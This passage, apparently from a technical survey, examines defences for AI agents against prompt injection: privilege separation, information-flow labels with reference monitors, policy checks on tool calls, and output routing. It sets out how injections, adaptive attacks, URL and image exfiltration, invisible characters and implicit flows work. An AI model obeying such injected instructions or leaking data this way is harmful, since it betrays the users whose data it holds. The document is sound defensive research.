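The method would suit Dana's original request quite well. The quarantined model could read the accountant's message and choose "savings account number", "tax reference", one of a few other items, or "none of these". The privileged model would look up the item and send it to the address Dana has stored for the accountant. A hostile message in the accountant's name could cause one listed item to be sent, but only to the accountant. If the application handled everyone's mail this way and replied to each sender, however, a stranger would only have to ask for the savings account number. The quarantined model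 would correctly identify the request, but the separation would not determine whether the stranger should have the number.

### Two agents in OpenClaw

In March 2026, Cheng and Tsao of the security company Trend Micro published *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, which measured how much protection a simple split of an agent's privileges gives. They took attacks from a public Microsoft competition in which people had tried to make an email assistant send unauthorised messages. Removing failures and duplicates left 22,899 attacks, of which 649 (2.83%) succeeded against a single gpt-5-mini agent with no added defence.

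The researchers then tried the 649 successful attacks on other arrangements. In the two-agent version, a reader agent sees the mail and can only store a summary, while an actor agent can send email but sees only the summary. They also tested structured output, in which the summary must fit named fields for the sender, the subject, the main content and any action items.

| Arrangement | Successful attacks, out of 649 | Rate |
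|---|---|---|
| One agent | 649 | 100% |
| One agent, structured output | 92 | 14.18% |
| Two agents | 2 | 0.31% |
| Two agents, structured output | 0 | 0% |

Isolation alone, with two agents instead of one, cut the number of successful attacks 323-fold by the researchers' calculation. Adding structured output reduced the number from two to none, which is small enough to be chance, but the much larger reduction from isolation is not.

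In the version where no attack succeeded, 63.7% of the injections still reached the reader's summaries and crossed the boundary to the actor, which didn't act on them. A simple filter looked for email addresses and typical attack phrases, but the researchers had set it to record matches without blocking them. Cheng and Tsao think the attacks failed because a summary strips away the persuasive framing that made the original text work.

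This is weaker than the dual-model design, where no outside text reaches the model with tools. Two of the fields hold free text, so whether the actor obeys injected instructions again depends on the model's judgement. The experiment can't support Cheng and Tsao's conclusion that the defence holds however convincing an attack is. The competitors wrote their attacks for an agent that would read the email itself, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody tried to write one that would survive a summary. The assistant's task was also to summarise mail. An agent with no tool for sending email would have scored zero too, and the paper doesn't measure how well the pair handles requests that need a reply.

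### Short hints in Twin Agent

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, July 2026) limits the length of the text that has to cross between its two agents. The Explore Agent reads everything but can't take privileged actions, while the Safe Agent acts but can't read untrusted text. At each step, the Explore Agent may send the Safe Agent a hint of at most 100 characters, or 200 in one of the tests. The Explore Agent can see what the Safe Agent has done so far, so it only has to supply what is missing for the next step. A detector checks every hint, and the Safe Agent is instructed to treat hints as information, not commands.

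The researchers tested the design on software repair (SWE-bench) and on office-style tasks with many tools (AgentDojo and DecodingTrust-Agent), using attacks that were not adapted to the defence.

| Test and model | Agent | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench with injected bug reports, GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| | Strict separation, no hints | 0.0% | 0.0% |
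| | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Undefended | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 95.0% | 10.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 95.0% | 3.3% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Undefended | 96.7% | 26.7% |
| | Twin Agent | 93.3% | 3.3% |

Strict separation stopped every attack on the software agent but also kept it from repairing any bugs, which confirms Jacob and colleagues' objection. With hints, the agent repaired as many bugs as the undefended one. On AgentDojo, CaMeL, a system that plans before it reads, also let no attacks through, but it completed only 30.9% of the tasks when given fewer retries than its designers allow. Twin Agent's average on AgentDojo does not show that completion fell from 90.5% to 66.7% in tasks that used the messaging service Slack, while it rose in the other three groups.

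Hu and colleagues then attacked their own software agent with knowledge of its design. They searched automatically for short messages that might persuade the Safe Agent, and placed text in the bug reports telling the Explore Agent to pass one on. The Explore Agent complied every time. The Safe Agent never carried out the attacker's action in single-step tests, but over complete tasks, where it received hints repeatedly, it did so in 11 of 232 cases (4.7%). None of those 11 attacks succeeded when the researchers repeated each one five times, so the original successes seem to have been largely due to chance. An attacker who can file unlimited bug reports could still succeed eventually. Attackers might also do better by optimising their messages over whole tasks, which the researchers found too expensive.

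Longer hints made the agent more useful but easier to attack, so the length limit sets the trade-off between usefulness and security. With hints of up to 100 characters, a task cost about twice as much as with the ordinary agent. The design has no formal guarantee, and its security depends on the assumption that a short message can't both pass the detector and mislead a strong model. This is plausible for the attacks in the software test, which tried to make the agent delete a file or write a secret code into one, because neither action has anything to do with fixing a bug. But a false fact like the notice of the accountant's new address would fit easily into 100 characters, and it contains no order for a detector to find.

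### Meta's Rule of Two

A developer who has to decide whether an agent needs any of these designs can start with a simpler test. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), until there is a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy input
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
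- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

Under Meta's rule, an agent that needs all three and can't start again with an empty context should not work without supervision. Meta based the rule partly on the lethal trifecta and partly on a 2019 Chromium guideline. The guideline, which Willison (2025) quotes in *Chromium Docs*, allows browser code to combine at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Browser programmers can often satisfy it by choosing a safer language, which users never notice. Agents have no equivalent option, so following Meta's rule always limits what the agent can do.

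An email assistant without A reads mail only from trustworthy senders. Without B, it works where there is no private data, such as a test environment. Without C, it writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft before it goes out. An agent may also change its combination during a session. For example, it could search the web with A and C, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before gaining access to internal systems.

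In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the rule because property C also covers harmful changes, which his trifecta leaves out. He considered the rule the best practical advice available at the time.

The rule is a minimum, and Meta lists several things it doesn't cover, including spam, an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges and false information in an answer. The rule also treats trusted recipients as a sufficient limit on C, but in the schedule example a stranger can still get the agent to tell John, a trusted recipient, things in Dana's name that she never said. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore warn against exempting emails to colleagues from review. A policy with that exemption would prevent data theft but not a forged request to approve something. Relying on trustworthy senders has a similar weakness, because Dana's accountant may forward a message that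 somebody else wrote. Starting with an empty context removes hostile text only if the agent has no long-term memory that could bring it back.

Supervision also has limits. In 2023, Willison predicted that people would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, and Meta also mentions users who confirm a warning blindly. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect reviewing drafts to be a fairly light burden on a desktop computer and a much heavier one through a voice assistant. If Dana asks for answers to all of today's mail and receives twenty drafts to approve, she may well notice a reply to a stranger that contains her account number, but she can't see the number if the draft hides it in characters that her screen doesn't show.

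## Information-flow labels and checks on tool calls

Dana can't see an account number hidden in a draft as invisible characters, but software can block the draft without detecting the number. It only needs a record that the model read both the number and a stranger's email before writing. Information-flow control is based on this idea. It labels data by trust and secrecy, carries the labels along as the agent uses the data, and checks them before the agent acts.

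### The reference monitor

The check must happen where an attacker can't bypass it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (James P. Anderson, 1972) examined a similar problem for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The study was mainly about a malicious user who is allowed on the machine and writes programs to take over its operating system. Its panel of experts concluded that adding controls to existing systems would not stop such a user. They also put little faith in mock attacks, because a failed break-in doesn't show whether the system is secure.

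The reference monitor, which dates from this study, is a component that compares every attempted access with a policy. Narisetty and colleagues give Anderson's three requirements for it:

1. The system always invokes it, so no access can go around it.
2. Nobody can tamper with it.
3. It is small enough for people to verify.

A runtime monitor for tool calls can meet all three. A language model that checks another model's calls can't meet the third, because nobody can verify how it will respond to every input. If an agent's browser fetches pages without going through the monitor, the first isn't met, however good the rules for the agent's other tools are.

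### Labels and how they combine

In 1976, Dorothy Denning proposed arranging security labels in a lattice. A lattice is a partially ordered set, in which A ⊑ B means that label B is at least as restrictive as label A. Any two labels have a join, written A ⊔ B, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Costa and colleagues start from two lattices with two labels each.

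| Property | Labels | Order | Join of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | L (public), H (secret) | L ⊑ H | L ⊔ H = H |
| Integrity | T (trusted), U (untrusted) | T ⊑ U | T ⊔ U = U |

Anything made from both secret and public text is therefore secret, and anything made from both trusted and untrusted text is untrusted. Pairing the two lattices gives four labels, from (T, L), which an agent may use freely, to (U, H), which it must handle most carefully.

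The label "secret" is too coarse for Dana, so her assistant labels data with lists of permitted readers instead. The join of two lists keeps only the people on both.

The rule for actions comes from Kenneth Biba's 1977 integrity model. A program that reads data below its own integrity level drops to that level, and a program can't write to anything above its level. Under this rule, once an agent's language model has read untrusted text, it may no longer authorise an action that requires trust.

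Costa and colleagues turn these ideas into two policies. The first allows a consequential call only if trusted data alone led to it. The second allows a call that sends data out only if every recipient is permitted to read that data. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, accept either condition for tools that send data out. Dana can then order any disclosure, but hostile text can at most cause the agent to send data to people already permitted to read it.

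Suppose Dana asks her AI agent to answer every urgent message in her mail. She has listed her accountant's usual address as a permitted reader of her savings account number.

| Event | Label of the new item | Label of the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Dana types her request | Trusted; anyone may read it | Trusted; anyone |
| The assistant reads the stranger's email | Untrusted; Dana and the stranger | Untrusted; Dana and the stranger |
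| The assistant looks up the account number | Trusted; Dana and the accountant | Untrusted; Dana only |
| The model proposes sending the number to the stranger | Untrusted; Dana only | The monitor denies the call |

The lookup goes ahead because it changes nothing and sends nothing out. The email to the stranger fails both conditions, because untrusted text influenced the decision and the stranger isn't a permitted reader. These conditions don't depend on how persuasive the stranger's email was or how the model disguised the number.

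If the accountant's email had been the only message in the context, the reply would have passed the second condition. A notice that the accountant's firm has a new address would fail, because the new address isn't on Dana's list. But if the assistant reads the accountant's email and the stranger's in the same context, Dana is the only permitted reader left, and the monitor denies the legitimate reply too.

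### How FIDES works

FIDES, the Microsoft system that Costa and colleagues built, avoids much of this by keeping restricted text out of the model's context:

1. Code around each tool labels the fields of the result separately. In an email, the sender's address might be trusted, because mail servers can authenticate it, while the subject and body are not.
2. FIDES compares each label with the label of the context. If a field would make the context more restricted, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
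3. The model can pass the variable to a tool unread, or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. It can limit the answer to yes or no, or to one item from a list. The answer goes into a new variable, and its label also records which type of answer it is.
4. The model can open any variable, but the context then takes on that variable's label.
5. Before each call, the policy check examines the label of the decision and of every argument. After a denial, the model receives a notice and can try something else.

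The dual-model design hides all outside text from the model that can call tools, whereas FIDES hides only what would change the context's label and lets the model decide whether to read it.

Suppose a user wants a calendar entry if any of three emails proposes a meeting. The main model asks a quarantined model for a yes or no and reads the answer. A policy can allow the calendar call because an attacker could influence the decision by only one bit. The quarantined model then extracts the date and participants into a variable, which the main model passes to the calendar without reading it. An attacker could still choose those details unless the policy also requires the call's arguments to be trusted.

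Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, which cover office work, travel, banking and Slack. They left out the constrained answers, which most of these tasks didn't need. With policy checks on, FIDES stopped every injection in the benchmark. With the checks off, 152 injections succeeded against a basic planner and 21 against FIDES. Some still succeeded against FIDES because a model that opens a variable can follow instructions inside it.

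The researchers labelled a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's injections used it, so no attack could come through a field wrongly marked as trusted. The test therefore doesn't measure how often that would happen in practice. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three attacks on FIDES as successful. The researchers reviewed such cases by hand and rejected them, for example because the policy had blocked the call or the attack had only altered some text.

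FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner with GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's reasoning model o1. The GPT-4o comparison, about 50% against 42%, is with a basic planner under the same policy checks. An unprotected planner did far better, as these completion rates without attacks show:

| Planner, with GPT-4o | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
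| Basic, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Some of the failures are by design. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, and FIDES won't let an untrusted file schedule a payment. Others happened because GPT-4o confused variable names or made calls it didn't need. With o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

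### Rules for one task at a time

FIDES needs its own planner, whereas *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that developers can insert between an existing agent and its tools. The check uses rules about tool names and arguments instead of labels on data, and it blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the rules, because writing them by hand for every request would be impractical.

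In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to do whatever an email from Alice lists as this week's tasks:

1. The policy-writing model reads the request and allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes rules that allow reading mail and posting to Slack.
3. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, finds that the new rules would allow calls that the old ones did not. The change therefore needs approval.
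4. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model restricts posting to that name. This only removes permissions, so it takes effect at once.
5. One of the recent emails contains an injection that tells the agent to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if the model is deceived and proposes a rule for sending email, the solver detects the expansion, and the approver can refuse.

On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, Progent lowered the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Only 6% of the policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

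The solver can't distinguish the change in step 2 from the one in step 5, because in both cases an email leads the agent to request more permissions. Shi and colleagues guarantee only that permissions never grow without approval. Whoever approves the changes still has to recognise the hostile one, and the developer can set Progent to approve every change automatically.

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues independently tested Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model they ran themselves. They also wrote an adaptive attack to get the policy-writing model to allow the malicious action by presenting it as a harmless step the user had already authorised. The table gives the attack success rates, averaged over three runs.

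| Application | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The 2.6% attack success rate is weak evidence that Progent withstands adaptive attacks. An attack tailored to a defence should do at least as well as a standard one, and this one did worse. Narisetty and colleagues think its harmless-sounding wording also made the agent less likely to obey, so the low rate may reflect a poor attack as much as a good defence. They tried only one handwritten template and didn't optimise its text automatically. They also didn't try to reach the attacker's goal using only calls that the rules already allowed.

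The sample was also small, with eight user tasks per application. The office tasks don't test Progent's protection, because the model ignored every injection there even without a defence. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, so some attacks may have failed only because the agent completed less work. The defended agent made about 15 times as many model calls per task as the undefended one. Progent's developers had reported success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2% for adaptive attacks with GPT-4o, which is consistent with the new result, but they had designed those attacks themselves.

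### Withdrawing tools before untrusted text arrives

A monitor can also protect data without labels on every value or rules for every call. When the agent first reads untrusted data, the monitor can permanently withdraw every tool that an injection could call. Dongol proves that this makes the agent relatively secure whatever its plan is, meaning that injections add no leaks to those the plan already allows.

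The theorem has several assumptions:

- A trusted planner fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted, and ordinary code carries it out.
- Every tool call and every untrusted read goes through the monitor, and outsiders can't see denials.
- Each instruction that the model obeys causes a single tool call, not a whole program.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. It doesn't look at a secret, or at the monitor's answers, to decide whether to obey.
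- The attacker sees the contents and order of the messages he receives, but not their timing. The proof doesn't count a difference in the number of messages as a leak.
- The run ends. A version for agents that run indefinitely adds the condition that the model can't go on obeying injections forever.

A real model could break the fourth assumption, for example by following an instruction to act only if Dana's balance is above a certain amount.

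Dongol's summarising agent leaked an account number when it could both read mail and fetch web pages. It becomes secure if the monitor withdraws the web-fetching tool when the email arrives. The agent can still complete the user's request, which never needed that tool.

The timing has to be exact. Dongol compares agents that give up the ability to send messages at different points:

| Order of events | What an injection can make the agent send |
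|---|---|
| Read the email, read a secret, withdraw the tool | The secret |
| Read the email, withdraw the tool, read a secret | Private data already in memory, such as data from an earlier session |
| Withdraw the tool, read the email, read a secret | Nothing |

Restoring the tool is also risky. An agent that handles successive requests needs to send messages again, but if the monitor restores the tool while an old email is still in the context, the model can follow instructions in that email. Dongol's solution is to restore tools only in a fresh session that keeps nothing the model has read.

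The theorem is less useful when Dana wants a reply to her accountant, because the assistant has to read his email before it can answer. Taking away the sending tool would keep the account number safe but make the task impossible. Dana could instead approve the message.

### Approving a tool or an exact call

An approval can release the wrong message if it isn't tied to a specific one. In one of Dongol's examples, a user called Alice approves a reply, and the monitor then permits the agent's next message whatever it contains. Before the agent sends the reply, the model follows an instruction in an email to send Alice's private data. The monitor lets the data out, which uses up the approval, and then blocks the reply Alice wanted.

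If Alice instead approves the exact recipient and text, an injected call can succeed only if it sends that same reply. An attacker can make the reply go out slightly early but can't change it. A small leak remains, because an attacker who times the messages can infer from an early reply that the private data he sought is identical to the text she approved.

Exact approvals take more effort, and people become careless. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Code users approve about 93% of permission requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. The high approval rate could be sensible if most requests are harmless. The falling attention is a bigger problem, because an attacker can wait until a user has already approved twenty requests.

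Kolluri and colleagues reduce the number of approval requests by letting the agent ask the user to endorse data. If a harmless email lists ten tasks, the user can declare the email trusted once instead of approving ten separate calls. But endorsing the email permits more than approving a tool or an exact call would, because every instruction in the email then counts as trusted, including any the user overlooked. Kolluri and colleagues offer no similar shortcut for secrecy, because whether data should be disclosed depends on who will receive it. They leave the design of approval screens that attackers can't manipulate to future work.

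### Wrong labels

A monitor enforces the labels it receives even when they are wrong, as when Dana pastes a stranger's text into her request and it is labelled as trusted. Narisetty and colleagues add that the deployed form of FIDES also treats unlabelled data as trusted. Treating it as untrusted by default is safer, but then a forgotten label blocks legitimate work.

Labelling a whole source as trusted is also risky if outsiders can write to it, as they could to Dana's calendar and to the customer records in the SalesBleed attack. In their tests, Kim and colleagues label package repositories (public sites from which programmers download code) as trusted. This is convenient for an agent that writes software, but almost anyone can publish a package on some of these sites.

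### Labels that spread

Nobody can tell reliably which parts of its context a model used, so the cautious rule is to label its output with the join of the labels on everything it read. Under this rule, one untrusted newsletter makes all later output untrusted, even if the newsletter is irrelevant. Costa and colleagues mention research that tries to identify which messages influenced an answer and then regenerates the answer from those messages alone, so that the new answer can have a less restrictive label.

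*Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) replaces labels with the names of the people who influenced an action, and allows the action only if all of them have permission to perform it. When Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with a figure from Ben's report, the update goes through only if both Ava and Ben have permission to change that record. The check uses the organisation's existing permissions, so it needs no separate policy. But the same rule would stop the assistant from acting on the accountant's question unless he had permission to send email from Dana's address.

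Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that their system never lets an action exceed the permissions of anyone recorded as influencing it. The proof assumes that the record leaves out no one who influenced the action. They make no claim about usefulness. Their AgentDojo runs only read data, so the runs don't test whether the system stops harmful actions. They trace their rule to Biba and note that LOMAC, which brought his rule to ordinary computers, also had to trade usefulness for security.

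### Information in the choice of action

Labels on data can miss what an agent's choices reveal. In an example from Dongol, a quarantined model answers a question about a user's private notes, and the agent sends an outsider a 1 or a 0 depending on the answer. Each message passes the check because both digits are public constants, but an injection can make the answer depend on something in the notes, and the outsider then learns one bit. This is an implicit flow, in which information travels through a decision rather than the data sent.

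FIDES, by Costa and colleagues, prevents secret data from reaching an outsider directly, but deliberately doesn't prevent him from inferring it from which tools the agent calls or in what order. An attacker who learns one bit this way and can repeat the attack can recover an account number bit by bit. Closing this gap completely would mean that an agent that had read anything secret could call hardly any tools with publicly visible effects.

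Blocking a tool call can also leak information. If injected instructions make an agent request a permitted web page when a secret digit is 0 and a forbidden one otherwise, the attacker may learn whether the digit is 0 from whether the permitted request arrives. An error message visible to outsiders could reveal even more.

### Policies written by a model

Narisetty and colleagues point out that letting a language model write Progent's rules makes the monitor harder to verify, and verifiability was Anderson's third requirement. The solver only compares each new policy with the previous one, so it can't detect that the first policy was too permissive. The first policy can be narrow if the request is to summarise one email. But if Dana asks the agent to answer everything urgent, the model has to allow replies to unknown people from the start, or she has to approve a broader policy for nearly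 every message.

### Fewer approvals for the same protection

In 2025, researchers mostly measured how much these defences limited agents by counting the tasks an agent could no longer complete. Kolluri and colleagues consider this unfair because it compares protected agents with agents that act without asking anyone, while real products often ask their users before consequential actions. They therefore count how many approvals an agent needs. With the model o3-mini, an agent that had to ask before every consequential action completed 24.3% of AgentDojo's tasks without any approval. Adding labels raised this to 35.5%, and FIDES reached 50.1%.

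Their own agent, Prudentia, completed 59.1% of tasks. It uses the same enforcement as FIDES, but its model can see the labels and each tool's policy, so it can choose a plan that the monitor will allow instead of learning what is forbidden when a call is denied. The model must also justify opening a variable before it opens it. With o4-mini and unlimited approvals, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals across the whole benchmark, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, and completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). These counts come from tests without attacks, and the researchers assume that a person would catch every malicious call.

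Many agents now do much of their work in a shell, a program that runs typed commands. A monitor can see that a call to an email tool will send an email, but a single shell command can start a script that reads hundreds of files and contacts several servers. FlowSh, the system that Kim and colleagues described in November 2026, therefore checks what a command does while it runs:

1. FlowSh runs the command in an isolated environment. It records each file that the command opens and each server that it contacts, and joins their labels.
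2. It checks each network request before forwarding it, because nobody can take back data that has already left.
3. It holds changes to files in a separate layer. When the command ends, it applies them if the policy allows, and otherwise asks the user.
4. It stores a label with each changed file, so a later session can't mistake downloaded text for the user's own.

Kim and colleagues describe a user who wants to compare a confidential design with published papers. One paper leads the agent to install a program that would send the design to an attacker. FlowSh lets the agent download and read the papers without interruption, and asks the user only about the installation and the program's attempt to send data.

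The FlowSh evaluation used GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 custom office and research tasks and on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark of shell work. The baseline was an agent under almost no restrictions. When approvals were available, the baseline agent asked for one before every call it couldn't guarantee was safe.

| | Unrestricted agent | FlowSh |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals per completed task, own tasks | 6.7 | 1.2 |
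| Tasks completed with approvals, own tasks | 96.1% | 88.2% |
| Approvals per completed task, Terminal-Bench | 9.7 | 0.4 |
| Tasks completed with approvals, Terminal-Bench | 77.5% | 67.8% |
| Tasks completed without approvals, own tasks | 94.1% | 58.8% |
| Attacks that succeeded without approvals, own tasks | 100% | 0% |

In the attack test, the researchers assumed that the attacker controlled everything the model produced after reading an injection, so the 0% doesn't depend on the model's own resistance. FlowSh also made the approvals more informative. In 39 of 45 attack runs with approvals available, it let all the harmless steps through, and its first approval request concerned the attack itself.

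Completed tasks took 17% to 34% longer with FlowSh, and 21 Terminal-Bench runs failed because they needed a program to keep running in the background, which FlowSh doesn't support. FlowSh also counts a file as read if a command only opens it, so labels can still spread too far.

Without approvals, FlowSh completed all 18 runs of the researchers' own tasks that used only trusted data, and all 6 that combined untrusted data with public data. It completed 6 of the 27 runs that combined untrusted data with confidential data, and 21 of them when an approver was available. Kim and colleagues simulated an approver who never makes a mistake, and they haven't tested whether real people make better decisions when they can see what a command would do.

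## Output routing

Output routing here means using rules outside the model to decide which recipient or channel each output may reach. FlowSh's check on each outgoing network request is an example. The term has no settled definition. In *AgentGate* (2026), for example, "routing" means using a trained model to choose which agent or action should handle a request.

Information-flow labels record who may read a piece of data. Output routing must also determine who will receive it, which can include people not named in the output.

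### Why output needs its own boundary

The effect of a model's output depends on the software that interprets it. Suppose a hostile email gets Dana's assistant to write a web address that ends with her account number. The address does nothing as plain text, but if a program requests it, the request sends the number to whoever runs the site.

| Output | What interprets it | What can happen without a click |
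|---|---|---|
| Plain text shown to Dana | Dana herself | Nothing leaves, though false text may mislead her |
| A link posted in a chat | The chat service, which may fetch the page to show a preview | The site receives the full address |
| An image address | A browser or mail program, which often loads the image at once | The site receives the full address |
| A tool argument | The tool's own code | The tool acts, for example by sending an email |
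| A message to another agent | Another model | That model may follow instructions in the message, using its own tools |

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) traced 917 model outputs through the code of 40 agentic systems and found that most never reach a person, so checking only the answers users read would miss them. About 48% of the outputs determined what the program did next or ran as code, and 40% of those were free text. In 227 cases, generated text went to another model. Including outputs that influence a decision through such a chain raises the 48% to 54%.

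*Silent Egress* (2026) tested attacks on an agent that automatically previews web addresses. In a locally run test system, hostile content caused an unintended network request about 89% of the time, while the agent gave its user a harmless-looking answer. Evaluations that examined only the answer missed 95% of the successful attacks. Monitoring network traffic produced no false alarms in the control runs. The best current models would probably comply less often, but a successful leak still wouldn't be visible in the answer.

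### The routing decisions

An application can handle each output in four steps:

1. **Identify the destination.** The application works out which program will interpret the output and who will be able to see the result.
2. **Decide whether the data may go there.** It compares the destination with the data's permitted readers, or applies a rule for that channel.
3. **Convert the output to a safe form.** It removes anything the receiving program might act on, such as image addresses, and anything a reader can't see, such as invisible characters.
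4. **Send, ask or block.**

Output addressed to the user can still reach someone else. Willison (2026) describes a weakness in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which let agents email the user's own inbox without approval. Displaying these emails could load images and so leak data to an attacker. An application that checked only the "to" field would have classified the emails as private.

The application has to convert the output before asking the user anything. If it changes a draft after Dana approves it, the message it sends is not the one she approved. Stripping out invisible characters first removes any account number hidden in them before she reads the draft.

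For Dana's assistant, the decisions could look like this:

| Output | Who would receive data | Conversion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account number, to the accountant's stored address | The accountant, who is a permitted reader | Plain text | Send |
| Account number, to any other address | Someone who isn't on Dana's list | Plain text | Ask, showing the recipient and the full text, or block |
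| Inbox summary with an image from a stranger's email | Dana, and whoever runs the image's site | Remove the image | Show to Dana |
| Request to a calendar agent for a free afternoon | The other agent, and anyone it contacts | Fixed fields for dates and times | Send |

The second case covers both the stranger and the accountant's supposed new office. If the application passes the account number by reference, it can check the recipient before inserting the number.

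Messages between agents need the same treatment as messages to people. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* recommends that an agent reading untrusted content return structured facts instead of raw text. It also warns that this creates a new route for injection if the main agent trusts those facts more than other tool results because they came from "us".

The application needs to keep questions rare enough that users still read them, and it needs a reliable way to recognise which calls to ask about. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always asks before calling a connected tool that is labelled as destructive. This rule protects the user only if the tool's supplier has labelled it correctly.

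### OpenAI's link check

Web addresses are difficult to route because an address both names a destination and carries data to it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), published in January, describes a check on the exact address:

1. A crawler discovers and records public web addresses, as a search engine does. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
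2. When an agent is about to load an address automatically, the application looks for that address in the crawler's index.
3. If the address is there, the agent may load it, whether it leads to an article or an image.
4. If not, the application either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation. The user can then decide whether to open it.

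If an address was public independently of Dana's conversation, nobody is likely to have built it from her private data. The tax authority's page on filing deadlines would probably be in the index, but the same address with Dana's account number added to the end would not, even though it points to the same site.

OpenAI gives two reasons for not simply allowing a list of trusted sites. Many legitimate sites forward visitors elsewhere, so a link can start at a trusted site and end at an attacker's. People also visit far more sites than a short list could contain, so a strict list would produce frequent false alarms, and people would learn to click through warnings.

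OpenAI calls the wider mechanism Safe Url. When it detects that information from the conversation would go to a third party, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and prompts the agent to try another way. It also covers bookmarks in OpenAI's Atlas browser and searches by the company's deep research tool. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of fail before this step because the model refuses to carry them out.

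The check took years to reach this form. The security blog Embrace The Red reported leaks through automatically loaded images to OpenAI in early 2023, and OpenAI added a first check that December without explaining how it decided which addresses were safe. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* recalls that the macOS and iOS apps lacked the check in places, and that changes around August 2025 stopped the attacks the blog had demonstrated. It considers the current design a significant improvement but notes that every new product team has to know about the check and use it. Anderson set the same requirement for a reference monitor, which every access must go through.

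A crawler also can't index private addresses, so if Dana's accountant shares a document through a link made only for her, the link would count as unverified even though it is harmless. The check covers only leaks through the address itself, so a page whose address passes can still contain false information or a prompt injection.

### Anthropic's rule for fetching pages

Anthropic's web-fetching tool uses a different test, which depends on where the agent got the address. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* says that Claude may fetch only addresses that the user supplied or that an earlier tool result, such as a web search, returned. Ordinary code enforces this rule, so if an injection persuades Claude to add private data to an address, the tool refuses the request. *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) reported in July 2026 that a researcher had found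 a gap in this protection, because the tool could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. Anthropic closed the gap by no longer letting the tool follow those links.

Under OpenAI's check, a model can load a public page whose address it remembers from training if the crawler has seen the page. Under Anthropic's rule, the address must first appear in search results or come from the user. Anthropic's rule may allow a page published an hour ago that OpenAI's check blocks, because a search might return the page before OpenAI's crawler records it. Anthropic's rule needs no index of the web, but it depends on correctly deciding which parts of the context may supply an address.

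Anthropic acknowledges a residual risk and advises developers to use the tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive. Developers can also limit the number of fetches or restrict Claude to a list of sites. However, letters from different alphabets can look identical, so a name that appears to be on the list may belong to someone else.

### Link previews

Neither check helps if another program makes the request. Chat services such as Slack and Discord fetch any address that someone posts, to show a title and a picture beneath the message. *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (Willison, 2024) points out that an agent with access to private data could leak it just by posting a link. The request comes from the chat service, so a rule on the agent's fetching tool doesn't apply to it.

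Developers can prevent this when they connect an agent to Slack by switching off previews for the messages it posts. PromptArmor found that people who use the agent OpenClaw through Telegram are exposed by default. Without previews, data would normally leave only if the user clicked the link. The application can reduce this smaller risk further by showing unverified addresses as plain text.

### Outbound limits on sandboxes

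Coding agents run commands that can contact servers directly, without a fetching tool. Developers can confine these commands to a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and servers a program can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that both limits are necessary. Without the network limit, a deceived agent could send out any secret it can read, and without the file limit, it could change the system to regain network access.

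Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. When a user turns it on, commands have no direct route to the network and must go through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks each server's name against a list of allowed servers. The list starts empty. When a command needs a server that isn't on it, Claude Code normally asks the user, though an organisation can have it refuse instead. These limits don't apply to Claude Code's own web-fetching tool or to MCP servers, which follow separate rules. By default the proxy also doesn't decrypt traffic, so it can't examine what a command sends. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can allow data exfiltration.

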